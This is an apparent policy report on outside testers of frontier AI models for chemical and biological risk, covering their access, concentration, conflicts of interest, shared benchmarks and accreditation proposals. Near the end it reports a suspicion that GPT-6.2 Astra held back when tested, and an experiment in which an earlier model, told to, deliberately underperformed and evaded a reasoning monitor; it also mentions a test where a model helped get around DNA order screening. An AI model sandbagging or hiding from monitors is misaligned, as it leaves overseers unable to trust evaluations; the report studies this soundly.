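Developers would need a stronger incentive to give evaluators deeper access. SecureBio suggests that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit their models and fix the problems found. Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check models and award a seal of approval. Neither idea has yet led to more access for any evaluator.

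**Pooled funding** has the best record of the remedies so far. Money from the Frontier Model Forum and its partners supported three completed projects: VCT, the test of bacterial threats and Active Site's trial. But the pool is running down, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. A regular series of trials would address an urgent bottleneck, but it is less clearly a narrow project.

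### When a later trial still helps

Under most of these remedies, the strongest evidence will arrive after a model is on sale. Righetti acknowledges that this makes sense only if the developer can largely reverse the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He does not think the proposal works if the possible harm in those months is too great or the next trial is too far off.

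A developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model after release. According to SecureBio, American officials feared in 2026 that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable and use its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions and public access returned. SecureBio presents this as a warning about improvised decisions. The episode does not show that anyone would withdraw a model because of a trial, whose results come more slowly and are usually less clear than a sudden alarm.

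Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot get the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards. If a trial found that the model was dangerous six months after its release, the testers could warn governments and DNA suppliers but could not recall the model. The evidence therefore has to come before release, which makes short access windows and slow trials a much more serious problem for open-weight models than for closed models.

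Even with a hosted model, tightening the safeguards takes longer than switching the model off. Righetti suspects that the filters developers now use for chemical and biological questions took teams of engineers months to build. He wants companies to develop such filters before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would lead them to switch the filters on.

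## How a small field concentrates influence

Evaluators that already have staff, money and a developer's trust can more easily get more of all three, so a few established evaluators get much of the work. How powerful this makes them also depends on whether others use their methods. If a hundred firms all used one firm's questions and pass mark, that firm would have enormous influence. But in a field of ten small firms that each tested one developer's models by their own methods, no firm could do much to change the general view of what is dangerous.

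Concentrated influence means that the same few bodies write the tests, run them, advise on thresholds and speak to lawmakers about the results. Each role is unobjectionable on its own, but combining them removes a check. People who run someone else's test have a reason to look for its faults, and an official who doubts a result can get a second opinion from the test's author only if someone else ran the test.

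Evaluators' influence also depends on whether someone acts on what they find. Anthropic says that external evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but an Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. OpenAI also decides for itself which capability level a model has reached. Evaluators can persuade these companies but cannot block a release.

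### Who tests for whom

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers used external evaluators. More is now public about OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the main biological passages of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the evaluator's own account. The table combines these sources with earlier ones. Companies whose rows are marked 2025 may have changed their practice since.

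| Developer and model | Outside chem-bio testers | Access | Evaluator's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Several versions, including helpful-only; three weeks | Published |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Sequitur Research | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Two unnamed experts in pandemic science | Helpful-only, in a secure setting | Withheld, apart from one verdict |
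| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Several versions, including helpful-only | Published |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | SecureBio and the British and American government institutes | Up to helpful-only; three weeks at most | Allowed with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model; who covered chem-bio risk is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
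| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | None; Anthropic ran tests that outsiders had helped to write | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed groups | Black-box, filters off; three to five weeks | Google staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed groups, subjects undisclosed | Helpful-only or base model; over five weeks | Allowed after xAI's review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | A Chinese state academy, on "general safety issues" | Helpful-only or base model; no limit on queries | Allowed without approval |
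| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max (2025) | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic name outside organisations that worked on chemical or biological risk. Google DeepMind and xAI may have hired SecureBio too, or groups that no other developer uses. A developer that mentions no outside testing may have done none, or may not have disclosed it.

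Chemistry has fewer outside testers than biology. The two government institutes tested GPT-5 on both. A year later, several outside organisations supplied questions or data for OpenAI's chemical and biological assessment of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credited only one of them, SecureBio, with testing the model, and SecureBio tested only biology.

Counting the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic have credited with chem-bio work, including those that only wrote tests, gives a longer list:

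| Organisation | Wrote tests used by | Tested models or graded results for | Developers crediting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI | 2 |
| Dyno Therapeutics | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic | 2 |
| Deloitte | Anthropic | Anthropic | 1 |
| Signature Science | Anthropic | None known | 1 |
| Center for AI Safety | OpenAI, Anthropic | None known | 1 |
| Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI | None known | 1 |
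| Sequitur Research | OpenAI | OpenAI | 1 |
| Frontier Design | Anthropic | Anthropic | 1 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None known | OpenAI | 1 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None known | OpenAI | 1 |
| FAR.AI | None known | OpenAI (ways around safeguards) | 1 |
| Gray Swan | None known | OpenAI (ways around safeguards) | 1 |

Only two of the twelve, SecureBio and Dyno, have credits from both companies, so the field is less closed than the repeated names make it seem. SecureBio writes tests for both companies, tests OpenAI's models before release, and has contracts with the European Union's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dyno's work with both companies is on a much narrower subject.

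System cards can also leave out contributors. Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that worked on VCT, only in a correction to its card for Mythos 5.

Two of the names may now refer to one firm, because Deloitte apparently took over the business of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, in 2024. OpenAI still lists Gryphon as its partner. Gryphon helped OpenAI write 60 multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down, covering all five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI still uses the questions but has never published them. Infobae reports that in October 2026 GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% on them, above the threshold of 80%, when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. It exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, and OpenAI left the model's rating at High.

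If Gryphon's staff moved to Deloitte, people from one firm have helped write tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Deloitte also supplied red-teamers for Mythos 5 and graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial. But OpenAI already has its 60 questions, and Deloitte does not necessarily have a say in how OpenAI uses them. OpenAI is considering retiring the set because models may have reached the highest score it can measure.

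### When developers share a test

A benchmark that several developers use can become their common definition of danger. VCT has come closest to this, but OpenAI and Anthropic use different thresholds for it. Anthropic considers a score notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%.

Both lines come from the same 36 virologists. If those virologists were unusually weak, both companies would have become concerned too early, and comparing their reports would not have revealed why. This matters little for today's leading models, because Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, nearly twice the higher line. It could matter for a smaller developer whose model scores close to either line.

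A fault in the answer key would spread in the same way. If 5% of VCT's 322 questions had the wrong answer recorded, about 16 correct answers would count as mistakes in every developer's results. SecureBio has partly checked the test by writing a newer version that is harder to answer with shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably were not inflating its score on the original. A version by another team would be a better check, since SecureBio could have repeated its own mistakes.

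An evaluator can also make a mistake in running a test. OpenAI's September card reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test. On 30 October, according to Infobae, OpenAI lowered the score to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. The correction was small and did not affect OpenAI's capability thresholds, which depend on other tests. But the wrong figure stood for eight weeks, and outsiders who saw only the score could hardly have noticed the error.

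Companies that use tests from the same developer may still apply different standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Dyno's tests of whether a model can predict which variants of a harmless virus shell will assemble. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and access to the web. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 against OpenAI's threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI took as one sign that the model was below its Critical level. Anthropic gives the model no labelled examples of the sequences in question and no internet access, and tests whether it can beat a standard protein model by reasoning alone. Opus 5 could, which Anthropic called a notable capability.

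The two results cannot be used to compare Opus 5 and Astra at this kind of biology, even though Opus 5 may appear better. Dyno wrote both tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose what each result would mean. Counting evaluators therefore overstates the influence of the test's author, because developers keep much of it.

The people who advise on thresholds are harder to identify. OpenAI's survey of 14 outside experts helped set three of its four current thresholds for Critical biological design. OpenAI has not named the experts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include staff of the organisations that write or run its tests. Publishing their employers, even without their names, would reveal little to an attacker and resolve most of the concern about overlap.

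### What the tested company controls

The developer decides who gets access to a model before its release, for how long and in which versions. It usually also has a say in what the evaluator can publish. Under terms the Future of Life Institute recorded in 2025, OpenAI's evaluators could publish freely about tests of released models but needed approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say on what its system card included. Anthropic could review an evaluator's report and possibly redact parts of it.

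Google DeepMind's arrangement gave its evaluators less control over the results. They chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated the severity of what they found and wrote the reports. Google also paid the evaluators for their time, which is not necessarily improper. But an evaluator that depends on one client and can't publish its own account has little protection if it disagrees with that client.

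SecureBio has earned money by licensing its tests to developers, and has publicly thanked OpenAI for "the opportunity" to test GPT-5.6 Sol. An organisation that wants to test a developer's future models has a reason to avoid offending it. But in the same report, SecureBio said that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. It ran that test after the model's limited release. Being able to test released models probably protects SecureBio's independence more than any promise made before a release.

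SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest public case of an outside chem-bio evaluator prompting a developer to change its model. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help get around DNA suppliers' checks on orders. With separate safety filters switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

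The model had refused these requests throughout when all its safeguards were on, so ordinary users would not have got answers. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because people can sometimes bypass filters and developers switch them off for trusted customers. It is less clear how broad the repair was, because OpenAI knew which test had exposed the problem, and a perfect score on that test is weaker evidence than a good score on a new one.

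OpenAI set the timetable, although SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release, so OpenAI learned of the problem in time to act. Customers and lawmakers could not read SecureBio's account until it was published on 2 December, two weeks after the model went on sale.

Developers also pay for evidence jointly, through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum helped fund both Active Site's trial, whose result suited developers, and VCT, whose result did not. These results do not suggest that the Forum pays for reassuring answers. It could still influence which questions researchers study, because those whose proposals do not interest it have few other sources of funding.

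### People who change jobs

Because there are few specialists, they often move between evaluators, companies and governments. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang was at Scale AI when he was first author of the study in which novices using AI models outscored expert virologists on VCT. He has been a research programme manager at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Steph Guerra moved from a federal testing team to RAND.

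Such moves spread knowledge that the field badly needs. A developer that employs a former evaluator should find it easier to run a sound trial, and a government without former testers may not know what to ask for. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it, and one who has joined a developer may know exactly what outside testers look for. There is no evidence that either happened with Zhang or Guerra. Testing organisations could reduce the first risk by barring staff from assessing any company they are discussing a job with.

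Specialists also bring their view of the danger to officials. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector and the founder of Gryphon Scientific, carried a sealed container of test tubes into a building next to the West Wing of the White House. According to RAND, he told officials that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. RAND calls the message powerful. Few of the officials could check it, because that would have taken a biologist with expertise like Casagrande's.

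Companies can also gain influence over public institutions. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab aims, among other things, to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to twice as much to the lab as the government has, and Google DeepMind will work with it. The lab is not starting with tests of models, so the conflict of interest lies mostly in the future, when it may judge models made by companies it depends on for many of its resources.

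### The case for a small field

Relying on a few evaluators can make results easier to compare. SecureBio argues that a score means the same thing for two models only if the testers use the same evaluation in the same configuration. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how SecureBio regularly runs its BioTIER refusal test on models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed between early October and early November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A system card describes a model at its launch, so it would not show a later change like this, and ten evaluators with ten different tests might have attributed the change to differences in their methods.

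Fewer evaluators also means fewer copies of hazardous questions and answers. Suppose each organisation holding a private dataset has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 3% with three holders and about 18% with 20. The real rates are unknown, and a careless newcomer's could be much higher than 1%, but the added risk is a good reason not to give every interested university the full dataset.

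The weakness of a small field is that its mistakes tend to coincide. Suppose two evaluators each have a probability *p* of missing a dangerous ability. The probability that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *p* is 20%, two evaluators with unrelated mistakes both miss the ability 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 12%, and with identical mistakes it is 20%, no better than one evaluator alone. A second organisation that uses the first one's questions therefore adds much less protection than one with its own.

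The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why different methods are useful. Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated, multi-week laboratory project with harmless organisms the model could carry out by itself. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sequitur found large improvements, whereas SecureBio found some gains and some losses. The two pandemic experts judged the model weak at coming up with new biological threats. If OpenAI had hired only one of these three groups, readers would have got a much simpler and possibly misleading picture.

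thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that the earlier model could have done this. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. But Astra was following instructions, and nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra did anything similar unprompted. A simpler explanation is that the three evaluators measured different abilities. If thezvi is right, though, several evaluators could all be fooled in the same way, and adding more of them would help very little.

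Several organisations could share responsibility for a common test. One could maintain the questions, two or three others could run them, and another could set the thresholds. This would keep the results comparable, limit the number of copies of the questions, and give each organisation a reason to examine the others' work.

### Rules that require evaluators

SecureBio wants the American government to require independent biological tests, and it would be an obvious candidate to run them. In its essay, it recommends standard tests and offers its own BioTIER as an example. It supports its warning about rising capabilities with its own Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score. An official who relied on the essay would be taking the warning, the measurements and the proposed policy from one organisation that stands to gain from that policy.

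The argument may still be right. SecureBio says that BioTIER is only one example and that federal incentives would encourage others to develop tests. It also leaves policymakers to decide who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas a self-serving evaluator might have claimed that power for itself. The index is the weakest part of the case, because Active Site's trial gives reason to doubt that models with higher benchmark scores make novices more dangerous in a laboratory.

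A rule of this kind might entrench SecureBio without creating much of a market for other evaluators. Its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took three working weeks. If ten developers each released three models a year and every model needed the same assessment, one team would need 90 weeks to do the work. Two teams working all year could do nearly all of it, and SecureBio can already run several large projects at once. Trials with human participants would need far more people, but a legislator who requires only "independent evaluation" may get the shorter assessments instead.

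A law's wording would also determine whether it created any demand for biologists or chemists. An auditor can read documents and interview staff to check whether a developer followed its own safety policy, without testing the model. Such an audit could reveal that the company had skipped a promised test, but not that a test was too easy. SecureBio avoids this problem by proposing tests specifically of biological capability, but its proposal leaves out chemistry. The European code goes further by requiring external evaluators for systemic risks that include chemical weapons, subject to its exemptions.

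Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme. A 2026 law directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether "Independent Verification Organizations" could check developers' systems against safety benchmarks and issue a seal that developers could show consumers when a system passed.

A consumer seal suits child safety better than chem-bio risk. Parents might well avoid a chatbot without a seal, but few customers would give up a useful model because it could help a stranger make a weapon, since the likely victims are other people. A seal would have more effect on chem-bio risk if governments refused to buy models without one, or if courts or insurers took it into account. Even then, the developers that disclose least would be the least likely to volunteer for one.

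An AI developer that chooses and pays its own verifier could look for the most lenient one. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and many critics blame this for the generous ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. A public body could prevent AI developers from shopping for leniency by collecting fees from all of them and assigning the verifiers itself, but this would help little if only one organisation were qualified.

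Accreditation, in which an independent body checks the evaluators, could increase the number that qualify. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for transparent independent assessments, AEF-1, provides some of the groundwork. SecureBio reviewed its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against the standard, but it did the review itself, so this does not count as accreditation.

The main danger is that established evaluators would write the requirements for testers and make their own experience the standard. Requiring five years of experience in chem-bio testing would exclude nearly everyone, because the field is hardly older than that. Secrecy already makes it hard for newcomers to build a track record, and an official list of approved testers could make that difficulty permanent.

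An accrediting body could test competence directly, much as laboratories that identify chemical weapons have to analyse samples of unknown content. A developer could prepare pairs of models, leaving a particular body of harmless virology out of one model's training data in each pair, and ask applicants to identify that model. Someone guessing would get all five of five pairs right only about 3% of the time. A university team with no previous contracts could pass such a test even if an established firm failed it. A version for chemists, based on ordinary industrial chemistry, would let developers find chemical evaluators without giving any applicant a dangerous question.
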